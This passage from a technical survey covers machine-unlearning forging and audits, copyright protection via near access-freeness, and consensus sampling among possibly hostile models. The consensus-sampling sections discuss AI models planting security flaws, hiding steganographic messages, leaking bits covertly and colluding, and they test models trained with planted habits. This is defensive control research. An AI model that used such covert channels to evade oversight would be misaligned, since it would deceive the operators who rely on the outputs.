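*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer can appear to have unlearned a record without changing the model. Each training step moves the model by the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. For example, in a model with a single parameter w, where the gradient of a record x is w − x, a batch containing the records 2 and 6 has an average gradient of w − 4, and so does a batch containing 3 and 5. If the owner of record 6 asks for deletion, the developer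 can replace 2 and 6 with 3 and 5 in the training log. Each step in the new log passes verification, and the final model is the same.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they found that it works on standard networks and datasets if the checker tolerates small numerical errors. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms. Inspecting a model, or even every intermediate model from its training, cannot establish that the developer deleted a record.

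Thudi and colleagues go too far when they add that forging invalidates all existing approximate methods. Forging refutes definitions that compare the parameters of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model. The (ε, δ) definition compares probabilities, and a model that both datasets can produce may still be far more likely with one than with the other. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees if someone verifies which algorithm the developer ran.

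Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) use cryptography to provide such a check in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*. The developer publishes short proofs that it trained the model on some dataset, that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure, and that it has not added the deleted record back since. The researchers tested the system on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks. A dishonest developer could still add the same data under a new identifier, which is hard to distinguish from an honest user adding a similar record.

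### An audit of certified and uncertified methods

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and colleagues audited several unlearning algorithms. They divided the candidate records into batches. In each run they chose half the batches at random, trained a model on them and the retain set, and then had the algorithm unlearn them. The auditor knew the initial parameters and the order of the training data but saw only the unlearned model, and had to guess which batches had been used to train it. If unlearning works, the distribution of the unlearned model is close to the same reference distribution whichever batches were chosen, so the guesses should be little better than chance.

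For CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the candidates were 4,500 photographs, or 10% of the data. The table gives the lower bounds on ε when the candidates were a random sample. The certified method is the model clipping described above.

| Method | Certified for this network? | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Yes | about 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set, no noise | No | 81.5 |
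| Training in reverse on the forget set, then fine-tuning | No | 79.5 |
| One-step update using slope and curvature | Only for convex models | 142.5 |

The last row is a good argument for audits because the method's proof is valid but assumes a convex training error, and the network's is not convex. Another certified method, rewind-to-delete, also had very small bounds, while the bounds for uncertified methods often exceeded 50 or 60.

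The contrast is less conclusive than it looks, because the tests differed. For the uncertified methods, each photograph was its own batch, so the auditor could collect evidence from thousands of guesses. Model clipping was tested with six batches of 750 photographs, and there are only 20 ways to choose three of the six. By the audit's formula, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used large batches because certified methods leak too little per record for small ones to work, but the auditor still did no better than chance. The bound also stayed near zero when they set the target ε to 100,000, so it is little evidence of the true value.

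The bound of 81.5 applies to all 2,250 photographs deleted in a run together. Spread evenly, it would be less than 0.04 for each, so it does not show that the method exposed any particular photograph. A low bound does not show that a method is sound either, since uncertified training in reverse scored only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays. The main test also assumes that δ is zero, whereas the certified methods allow a small positive δ.

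### Altered copies of deleted images

An unlearned model may treat a deleted photograph as a retrained model would, yet recognize slightly altered copies of it more often than the retrained model does. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) call this residual knowledge in *The Unseen Threat*. They measure it by randomly altering a deleted image many times and dividing the number of copies that the unlearned model labels correctly by the number that a retrained model labels correctly. A ratio above 1 suggests that traces of the image remain. With alterations of size 0.03, too small to notice, they found residual knowledge in more than 7% of the deleted CIFAR-10 images. They warn that someone who has withdrawn from a face-recognition payment system might remain exposed, because an attacker could craft an altered image that the system still accepts.

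This does not contradict the certificates. Searching for a revealing alteration is post-processing of the model, so the (ε, δ) guarantee covers it. Hsu and colleagues prove that some disagreement between unlearned and retrained models is inevitable, but with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, their theorem guarantees only about a 3 in 100,000 probability of disagreement. The theorem also assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. Two models retrained with different random choices would also disagree on some altered images, so the 7% should be compared with that rate.

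Residual knowledge is more worrying for uncertified methods, which have no such guarantee. Hsu and colleagues propose further training that penalizes a model for recognizing altered copies of deleted images. Their model took more than 30 passes to relearn the deleted CIFAR-10 images, while a model from a similar method without altered copies took one. However, their model mislabelled 14.6% of the deleted images, against 9.5% for a retrained model. Unusually poor performance on someone's photograph can also reveal that it was deleted, which is why the definition limits the probabilities in both directions.

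Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that small changes to the parameters also recovered far more deleted knowledge from several unlearned models than from a retrained model. They call such unlearning shallow and prove limits on recovery for certified methods.

### Why deleting data may not remove an ability

Some developers hope to use unlearning to remove dangerous abilities, such as knowing how to make a pathogen more infectious. Certified unlearning does not do this, because its standard of comparison is a model retrained on the remaining data. If a developer deletes one virology paper and the model can learn the same method from fifty others, the retrained model is just as dangerous, so even perfect unlearning, with ε and δ both zero, leaves the ability in place.

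When the goal is to remove a person's data, the forget set is a list of records. But nobody can list all the documents that contribute to an ability, and a model may combine harmless documents into a harmful answer. Deleting a whole field from the training data might work, but it would also remove knowledge that doctors need, and the developer would still have to test whether the retrained model was safe.

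*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) concludes that researchers should stop using the retrained model as the standard and instead prove limits on how often a model produces unwanted outputs. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay prefer a model that saw a person's data but is certified not to reveal it to one that never saw the data but might reveal the same facts anyway. They also object that models with similar parameters can behave very differently. That is true, but the (ε, δ) definition also limits differences in behaviour, because its guarantee is preserved under post-processing.

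Their objection to the retrained model is stronger. The (ε, δ) inequality holds for any question, but it can limit dangerous answers only if the reference model rarely gives them, and retraining on less data does not ensure that. Conformal prediction, the statistical method they favour, has a different weakness. It measures a model's errors on a sample of test cases and guarantees a similar error rate on new cases of the same kind, but someone trying to extract a dangerous answer will not choose questions that resemble the sample.

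## Copyright: output compared with a model that never saw the work

A generative model may reproduce a copyrighted work from its training data. It keeps no record of where its outputs come from, so a designer or programmer who uses one can't easily check whether an output is copied. To prove infringement under US law, a copyright owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. If two poets independently write the same poem, each owns the copyright in their own.

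In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) based their definition of near access-freeness on these two requirements. Like certified unlearning, the definition takes its reference distribution from a model trained without the item in question, but it compares the models' outputs instead of their parameters.

### The definition

For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

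p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

Let V be the set of outputs substantially similar to C. Adding up the inequality over V gives

p(V | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(V | x),

so the model is at most 2^k times as likely to copy C as a model that never saw it. The bound is useful because safe_C should almost never hit on C by chance. Suppose it gives each word of a 100-word passage a probability of 1/8. It then writes the passage with probability 2^−300, and with k = 10 the real model does so with probability at most 2^−290. The same factor of 1,024 would be a weak privacy guarantee, with an ε of about 6.9. Vyas and colleagues point out that a few leaked bits can give away a diagnosis, whereas copyright does not protect short phrases.

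If a user pastes C into the prompt and asks for a copy, safe_C will reproduce it, so the definition permits the real model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor.

### Two models trained on separate halves

Training a separate safe model for every work would be hopeless. Vyas and colleagues need only two. They split the data into halves so that each work appears in only one of them, and train a model on each, q₁ and q₂. Whichever model did not see C serves as safe_C. The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they sum to 1:

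p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x).

Since the minimum is no larger than either probability, p(y | x) is at most 1/Z(x) times each of them, so k is at most log₂(1/Z(x)). The sum Z(x) equals 1 minus the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. Therefore

k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV).

A distance of 0.5 gives a k of at most 1, so the probability of copying at most doubles. For example, suppose each model recites a memorized work half the time and otherwise behaves like the other:

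| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Minimum | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the first half | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work in the second half | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Harmless outputs become twice as likely, and the combined model never recites either work. If a work may appear in up to m training items, m + 1 parts are enough, because at least one part must lack it. (Researchers have since adapted this construction to safety, with unsafe outputs in place of copied ones.)

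A second version starts from a model trained on all the data. It draws an output, discards it if the full model is more than 2^k times as likely to produce it as either half-data model, and tries again. Vyas and colleagues tested this on small photographs, after adding many copies of two images that stood in for copyrighted works. With k set to 500, the program discarded 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples from the resulting model matched the two images. They estimate that a safe model would produce a particular image exactly with a probability of about 2^−7680, so an exact copy would remain extremely unlikely even if it were 2^500 times as likely. The estimate doesn't cover similar images, to which copyright law also applies.

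### Differences from differential privacy

The inequality resembles differential privacy with k in the role of ε, but it limits something else:

| | Differential privacy | Near access-freeness |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay close | The distribution of trained models | One model's distribution of outputs |
| Prompts covered by the stated limit | Any number | One |
| Added noise | Necessary for any useful algorithm | Unnecessary |
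| Direction | Both | Only increases in probability |

A near access-free model may store its entire training set in its parameters, as long as its outputs do not show it. Developers can apply the construction to any training method. The definition can also reject a model that copies nothing. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical algorithm that ignores its data and always produces the same original work. The algorithm is perfectly private, but it fails near access-freeness if the chosen safe models would rarely produce that work.

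### How a near access-free model can copy

Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can satisfy the definition and still hand over its training data word for word. (This is not the Cohen who worked on randomized smoothing.)

The first proof uses many prompts. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so it copies nothing. The real model answers the prompt "1" with the first bit of its training data, "2" with the second, and so on. Each of these answers has probability 1 under the real model and 1/2 under the safe model, so k is 1, and a user who asks for every bit obtains the whole dataset. A smaller k slows the extraction but doesn't prevent it. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct bit about 53.6% of the time, and a user who repeats the question about a thousand times and takes the majority answer will be right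 99% of the time.

Near access-freeness limits each answer separately, so over n prompts the permitted factor grows to 2^(nk), with no limit on n. Differential privacy avoids this because training uses the data once, under a fixed ε, and every later prompt is post-processing of the finished model. Near access-freeness does not protect the model itself, so each prompt queries the copyrighted data again.

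Cohen's second proof uses only one prompt and builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke. Copyright protects a work's expression but not its ideas, so anyone may ask for a rhyming book of advice about facing life's setbacks. Suppose the training algorithm gives each model a lookup table that returns a stored book's text when a prompt states the book's ideas. If only q₁'s table contains such a book, q₁ outputs it with probability 1, while q₂ might output the same text with probability 10^−50. Every other text has probability zero under q₁, so the minimum of the two models' probabilities is zero for every text except the book. Rescaling then raises the book's probability from 10^−50 to 1.

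This does not contradict the theorem about the construction. On that prompt the total variation distance is almost exactly 1, and k is about 166 bits, just large enough to allow copying with certainty. The two models may agree closely on ordinary prompts, but they disagree on a prompt derived from a training work. The second proof therefore shows that the construction, whose k varies with the prompt, can fail to prevent copying, while the first shows that the definition can fail to do so even when k is small for every prompt.

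Both models are contrived, and Cohen concedes that near access-freeness may protect well in many natural settings, but there is some evidence of problems in practice. In 2024 Xiang Li and colleagues attacked an image generator protected by a variant of the discard-and-retry method. Using a training image's original caption, they got a close copy in 0.4% of single attempts, and in 13.6% of attacks that kept the best of many attempts. Cohen considers the first figure more meaningful, because a caption of a few words contains nothing copyrightable.

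He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) still use the definition in *Anchored Decoding*, which keeps a large language model close to a small one trained only on openly licensed text. Each token has a budget for departing from the small model, unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the total for one response stays below a limit K. In tests on 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the two models. The limit still applies to one prompt at a time, and mainly to the average of log₂(p/safe) over the model's outputs, which allows rare large departures. For the passage with a safe probability of 2^−300, an average of 10 bits permits copying about 3% of the time. He, Hayase and colleagues show that their guarantee can also use the maximum.

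### Clean-room protection

Cohen calls a training algorithm tainted if a single fixed user who knows only the ideas of some work in the dataset can copy training data with more than 99% probability, whatever the dataset is. Such a user can't be to blame, because nobody can know the text of every possible dataset in advance. Near access-freeness permits tainted algorithms, and Cohen looked for a definition that rules them out.

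No definition can stop a user who wants to copy, since that user could type out a book without any model. Cohen's definition therefore protects only users who would have avoided copying anyway. The idea comes from reverse engineering, where a company gives its engineers a description of what a rival's product does but doesn't let them see the product, so that if they build something similar, they have done so independently.

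In the definition, a user is any procedure that sends a model as many prompts as it likes, draws on whatever the user already knows, and ends with a finished work. For each copyrighted work c, imagine the same user with a model trained after the removal of c and everything derived from it. This is the clean room for c. The definition has two parameters:

- A user is β-blameless if, in the clean room for each c, the chance of producing something substantially similar to c, or to any other copyrighted work that the full training data does not draw on, is at most β.
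- A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model has a chance of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work.

This addresses both earlier failures, because the probabilities concern the finished work after any number of prompts, and the user may know the ideas of every work in the data or even own a copy of the book. Cohen proves that clean algorithms cannot be tainted, as long as people can express the same ideas in enough sufficiently different ways.

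Differential privacy implies this protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. The real dataset and the clean-room dataset then differ by at most one item, so they are neighbours or identical. Everything the user does is post-processing of the model, so the chance of copying c is at most e^ε · β + δ. If the data draws on N copyrighted works, adding up these chances, plus β for all the works it does not draw on, gives

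κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

With ε = 1, N = 20,000, β at one in a billion and a negligible δ, κ is about 1 in 18,000. The bound weakens quickly as the dataset grows. For ε = 5 and N = 200,000, Cohen reports that someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about 10^−6, while a novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs 10^−15. These figures seem to leave out the factor e^ε. With it, the formula gives about 3 × 10^−9 and 3 × 10^−17. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10^−6 or 10^−9, which would make the toast borderline and the novelist's target unachievable. Multiplying by N is pessimistic, however, because a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble most of the works in the data.

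The guarantee has to depend on something like β, because a privately trained model can still produce text that was easy to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that private training limits the risk of extracting training data when the text is hard enough to guess beforehand, whereas *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) concludes that it does not limit that risk at all. At ε = 5 and δ = 0, an attacker with one guess recovers a secret passage at most 1% of the time if nobody could have guessed it beforehand with a probability above 1 in 15,000. Most long passages meet that condition, but a stock phrase may not.

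Golden data is harder to obtain. Removing duplicates isn't enough, because a parody and an authorized translation of the same novel still count as two items derived from it. Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset for training a large model from scratch, but thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible for fine-tuning. The guarantee would then cover only copying from the fine-tuning data. If the original model had memorized some other novel, the clean-room model would contain it too, and a user who got the novel's text from the clean-room model would not count as blameless.

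Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. When asked why people should be able to avoid copying works they know well, Cohen admits to having no good answer except that they do avoid it every day.

### Whether copyright reduces to privacy

Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that definitions of this kind are both too strict and too lenient. The definitions are too strict because copyright law allows, and often encourages, authors to borrow. Anyone may use works whose copyright has expired, take facts and ideas from protected works, or copy expression where the law counts it as fair use. The US Supreme Court ruled for the rap group 2 Live Crew after it copied parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody.

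A more permissive choice of safe model does not easily make room for parody. Suppose the safe model for a song is trained on it so that it can write parodies, but the safe model for some novel is not trained on the song. A near access-free model must keep its output close to that of both safe models, so it can hardly write the parody.

The definitions are too lenient when protected expression reaches the model through something other than the original work. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still infringe Goldsmith's copyright, so removing only the photograph from the training data would not produce a safe model.

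Cohen accepts all of this but calls the claim that copyright reduces to privacy a straw man. Cohen means clean-room protection as a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement, not as a test that courts could apply. Such a condition is still valid, though wasteful, if it is too strict, but it is useless if it is too lenient. Cohen's definition therefore removes derived works along with the original, which handles the Warhol case if someone can identify all the derived works. The drawback of strictness remains, because private training limits the influence of any single work, including influence that the law would favor.

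Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, dispute the legal reasoning behind near access-freeness. Independently creating the same work is not infringement, but someone who copied it cannot escape liability by showing that they would have produced it anyway. Even unconscious copying infringes, as a court found when George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" reused the melody of an earlier hit. A model trained on a work has had access to it, even if its outputs closely match those of a model that was not trained on it. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also doubt that developers can find every near-duplicate. In one case, stronger filters found some examples repeated more than 60,000 times in data that was supposed to contain no duplicates.

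Cohen agrees that the proposed defence would fail in court and calls access a red herring. Cohen sees the comparison with a safe model only as a way to prove that substantially similar outputs are rare, since without a similar output there is no infringement to excuse. Cohen suggests that when copying happens, the model's provider should pay if the work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could check this by examining the data, without judging whether the user was blameless.

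## Consensus sampling: unsafe outputs bounded by the safest models

The copyright construction combines two models whose developer knows what each was trained on. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) adapts the construction to safety, where some of the models may be hostile and nobody knows which. Its method makes the group nearly as safe as its safest members, without needing a definition of "unsafe".

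Consensus sampling is meant for harms that inspection can't find. A hostile model could plant a security flaw in a program, or hide a secret message in an ordinary picture, a technique called steganography. Researchers have proved that no inspector, human or machine, can reliably detect all such flaws and messages. But language models can calculate how likely they were to produce a given response. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai (2025) points out that a person can't say how likely they were to draw a particular picture of a cat. If one model wrote a response and a second model was about as likely to write it, using the response is about as safe as using the second model.

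### The algorithm

Suppose an operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. The operator also chooses R, the maximum number of attempts. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest, divided by the average of all k.
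4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

In an example with three models and s = 2, models A and B are safe, and C always gives the same unsafe answer. A and B each give that answer with probability 0.001. They share one good answer, and each also has a good answer of its own.

| Response | A | B | C | Chance of acceptance if drawn | Chance of being returned per attempt |
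|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared good answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 75% | 0.3 |
| A's own answer | 0.399 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's own answer | 0 | 0.399 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe answer | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 |

A plain mixture, which picks a model at random and uses its output, gives the unsafe answer about a third of the time. Consensus sampling draws that answer just as often but almost always rejects it.

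The algorithm also rejects good answers that only one model gives. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the only model able to give such an answer could also be malicious. They cite a random-number generator that NIST standardized. It looked well designed but turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the US National Security Agency.

### Why the bound holds

In one attempt, the algorithm draws y with probability equal to the average of all k model probabilities. Step 3 divides by the same average, so it cancels. The chance of returning y in one attempt is therefore

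g(y) = (p₍₁₎(y) + … + p₍ₛ₎(y)) / s,

where p₍ᵢ₎(y) is the i-th smallest of the k probabilities. Now let U be any set of outputs and S any group of s models. The s smallest probabilities can't add up to more than the probabilities from the models in S. Adding up g(y) over U shows that one attempt returns something in U with probability at most the average of pᵢ(U) over the models in S. There are at most R attempts, so

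Pr[output ∈ U] ≤ R · (average of pᵢ(U) over S).

Since S can be any group of s models, it can be the safest s models. Kalai and colleagues call this property R-robustness when it holds for every U. In the example with R = 10, the risk is at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. The actual risk is about 0.003, because the algorithm usually accepts something within a few attempts.

### How often it abstains

Let Z be the probability that a single attempt returns a response, which is the sum of g(y) over all responses. The attempts are independent, so the algorithm abstains with probability exactly (1 − Z)^R. In the example, Z is 0.3 and R is 10, so the algorithm abstains about 3% of the time.

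Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of A and B is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove that if most of the models are safe and the safe ones have overlap Δ, then Z is at least Δ/s, whatever the others do. A and B have an overlap of 0.6, which gives the 0.3. Without a safe majority the bound on risk still holds, but a hostile model can force the group to abstain on every prompt by giving only responses that no other model would.

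Limiting the number of attempts removes one weakness of the copyright construction. In Cohen's example of the stored book, rescaling raised the book's probability from 10^−50 to 1. With ten attempts and s = 1, consensus sampling returns the book with probability at most 10^−49 and otherwise abstains.

However, the bound counts an abstention as safe, so when the safe models seldom agree, it can hold even if every answer the user sees is unsafe. Suppose A and B never give the same response. C can predict their responses and gives only the occasional unsafe ones, each at least as often as A or B does. Each harmless response now comes from only one model, so the algorithm rejects it, but each unsafe response comes from two. In ten attempts at a prompt, the algorithm has a 99% chance of abstaining and a 1% chance of giving an unsafe answer. This satisfies the bound of 0.01, but a user who resubmits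 the prompt until an answer appears will get an unsafe one.

### Comparison with differential privacy

The inequality has the same form as differential privacy with δ = 0 and R in place of e^ε, so R = 10 corresponds to an ε of 2.3. It holds for every set U, just as differential privacy holds for every event, so it still holds after post-processing. For example, the responses that a spy would decode to a particular hidden message are one such set U.

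The reference distribution is the average of the safest s models. Unlike a model retrained without a record, these models are already being run by the operator, who can't tell which ones they are. The inequality limits only increases in probability, as near access-freeness does. Replacing a single model can still turn a group that nearly always answers into one that nearly always abstains. Kalai and colleagues give this sensitivity to a single model as the technical difference from differential privacy.

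A bound of 10 times the safe models' risk is useful only if that risk is very small. Kalai notes that if attackers can trick each model into a harmful answer 5% of the time, multiplying that rate by 10 leaves little protection. The method is suited to preventing deliberate sabotage, such as hidden messages and planted flaws, which a safe model should almost never produce by accident.

Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information a hostile model can covertly convey. They prove that the output has the same distribution as if the safe models alone wrote R responses and someone who knows all the models then picked one or none of them. The hostile models can affect only this choice among R + 1 options, so they can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits per output, or about 3.5 bits when R = 10.

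These limits weaken with repeated use. The bits add up, so about 37 responses could carry a 128-bit encryption key. The risks add up too, so a bound of 0.01 per response reaches 1 after 100 prompts and no longer guarantees anything. Near access-freeness has the same weakness. In consensus sampling, it arises because every prompt queries the untrusted models again.

### Low overlap between real models

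Small differences in style can leave two models with little overlap in their long responses. Suppose two models differ only in how they choose between two synonyms, with one model picking the first synonym 60% of the time and the other picking it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single choice but about 0.04 for 100 independent choices. If those two are the safe models in a group of three, consensus sampling with ten attempts could abstain about 80% of the time. Real models may overlap more, since a model that starts with one convention tends to keep using it. But Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained by the same method.

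*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) tested consensus sampling on fine-tuned language models. The researchers trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model to end every answer with a joke, representing a useful skill. One copy also learned to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:", representing unwanted habits from a bad data supplier. Consensus sampling, with s = 1 and up to 64 attempts, abstained on all 64 requests. In a second test, the two models had picked up hidden preferences for pandas or eagles from training on number sequences. Consensus sampling rarely abstained in this test, but it let through more of the preferences than the best alternative.

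Those alternatives look for agreement on each token instead of on the whole response. The simplest gives each possible next token the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. "Eagle" is likely under only one model, so it is almost never chosen, and the answer continues with words that are likely under both. This rule kept the joke in 305 of 320 responses and produced neither prefix. However, it loses the guarantee, because each rescaling can raise a response's probability. Over hundreds of tokens these increases multiply, so no fixed R holds for the whole response.

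Narang and colleagues then trained a new model on 2,000 responses generated this way, and it behaved almost identically. Training a new model could also stop the leakage of consensus sampling from growing. If the 2,000 responses came from consensus sampling with R = 10, hostile models could pass on at most about 6,900 bits in total, which is still enough for several encryption keys. Everything the new model did afterwards would be post-processing, so it would not add to that total.

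Kalai and colleagues suggest designing models to overlap. Overlap is easy to achieve for a yes-or-no decision. For longer answers, several large models could each write a short hint for the same small, trusted model, which would then write the response. The algorithm could also multiply every acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. It would then abstain much less, but the bound on risk would be 2^L times as high and each response could leak L more bits. Kalai and colleagues defend this looser bound by analogy with differential privacy, where people often use a larger ε than the worst-case theory justifies.

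### Reliable consensus sampling

A December 2025 follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026), removes abstention altogether. It argues that a group of models that often refuses to answer is of little use, and that hostile models can cause more refusals by giving good responses a very low probability. Its method, reliable consensus sampling, runs the same R attempts but keeps the rejected responses. If all the attempts fail, a "trace phase" takes the s rejected responses that had the highest chances of acceptance, adds up the k − s largest model probabilities for each, and returns the response with the largest sum.

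The bound on risk gains a second term:

Pr[output ∈ U] ≤ R · (average risk of the safest s models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(U),

where ρ(U) is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. Cui and colleagues call this term negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But it shrinks slowly if Z is tiny, as it may well be for long responses, and a larger R increases the first term.

The second term matters even in the three-model example, where Z is 0.3. The trace phase runs about 3% of the time, usually with the shared good answer and the unsafe answer as its two candidates. Since k − s is 1, the phase compares the largest single probability for each, which is 0.6 for the good answer and 1 for the unsafe one. It therefore returns the unsafe answer, which raises the overall risk from about 0.3% to about 3%.

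Cui and colleagues tested both methods on simulated groups, in which the unsafe models' probabilities were altered versions of those of real language models. They report a "safe rate", the share of cases in which the final response came from a safe model. Subtracting this and the abstention rate from 100% gives the last column:

| Unsafe models | Method | Response from a safe model | Abstained | Response from an unsafe model |
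|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 71.79% | 7.82% |
| | Reliable consensus sampling | 82.88% | 0% | 17.12% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 82.95% | 15.60% |
| | Reliable consensus sampling | 67.90% | 0% | 32.10% |

The new method has a far higher safe rate, and a larger share of its answers comes from safe models. But it returns responses from unsafe models about twice as often, because it answers every prompt. Which method is better depends on whether a refusal is worse than a harmful answer. For the planted flaws and hidden messages that motivated consensus sampling, the harmful answer is usually worse. The safe rate is an imperfect measure, since an unsafe model can write a harmless response.

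When someone later judges a response unsafe, another variant finds the model that gave that response the highest probability and excludes it from similar tasks. In the simulations, the excluded model was unsafe about 90% of the time. This variant can't help with harms that nobody can detect.

### Flaws that the models share

Every version requires s models that are safe on the given prompt. To exploit a hidden trigger, an attacker would have to plant it in more than k − s of the models. Jailbreaks are harder to stop because some prompts work on many models, even those trained by different developers. Narang and colleagues combined four models using a token-level rule that required support from three, and found that shared flaws still reached the output. With one, two and three models trained on bad medical advice, the combined system gave 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80, respectively.

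Buying models from different companies is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. How often a whole group fails together varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models tested were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but that each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. It also shows that an operator can't calculate how often all the models fail at once from correlations between pairs, and so has to measure it directly.

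Wrong answers in an exam are weak evidence about sabotage, which a model might commit only in rare circumstances, but they do suggest that operators can't assume models' flaws are independent. Using models that different teams trained by different methods makes a shared flaw less likely, but it also makes abstention more common because the models are less likely to give the same answer.

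## Approximate truthfulness in mechanism design

Consensus sampling limits how far one hostile model can shift a group's output. People in auctions and elections may similarly try to shift the outcome by misreporting what they want. Mechanism design, a branch of economics and computer science, looks for rules that give people no reason to misreport. A set of rules, or mechanism, is truthful if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at $100 gains nothing by bidding $80, because a lower bid doesn't reduce the price she pays if she wins, and she loses the painting if someone else bids $90.

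"Truthful" here describes the rules, and it concerns only people's reports of their own preferences. This is separate from whether an AI system's statements are true, so a program that makes false statements about every other subject could still run a truthful auction.

Few mechanisms are exactly truthful. In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) recall a theorem that, if people may have any preferences, every non-trivial truthful mechanism lets one person dictate the outcome. Payments avoid this problem when the goal is to maximize the total value to the participants, but not in general. Designers therefore often settle for mechanisms in which a person can gain only a little by lying.

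### A limit on what a lie can gain

In 2007 McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that differential privacy supplies such a limit. Treat the participants' reports as the dataset, and let M choose an outcome o, such as a price or the site of a school. Let t be the reports when a certain person is honest, and t′ the same reports with her lie in place of the truth. These are neighbouring inputs. If her utility u(o) always lies between 0 and 1, the inequality for average scores in the PixelDP proof also holds for her average utility. With δ = 0 it reads

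E[u(M(t′))] ≤ e^ε · E[u(M(t))].

Her gain from lying is therefore at most (e^ε − 1) · E[u(M(t))], which is no more than e^ε − 1. For small ε, this bound is about ε. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.105, about a tenth of the most she could have at stake. If she has a million dollars at stake, the bound is still about $105,000, so ε has to be small where stakes are high.

The designer doesn't need to know what anyone wants, because the bound holds for every utility function in that range. *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) also proves the converse. If no change of report can raise anyone's expected utility by more than a factor of e^ε, for any non-negative utility function, then M is ε-differentially private. Suppose a person's utility is 1 for outcomes in S and 0 for all others. Her expected utility is then the probability of S, so the limit on how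 much it can rise is the definition of differential privacy.

Group privacy limits how much a coalition can gain by lying. Slides by Avigad (2008), also titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, state that k people who coordinate their lies can raise their combined expected utility by a factor of at most e^(kε), even if they pay one another. The painting auction has no such limit. If two bidders value the painting at $100 and $90 and nobody else would pay more than $20, the second bidder can agree to bid $10. The price then falls from $90 to $20, and the two can share the $70 saved.

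Because differential privacy composes, its limit on the gain from lying extends to repeated sales. A shopper might lie this week to get a lower price next week, which could be profitable in a mechanism that is truthful only for a single sale. If each of ten sales has an ε of 0.01, the whole series has an ε of at most 0.1, so lying this way can raise her expected total utility by at most 10.5%.

### The exponential mechanism

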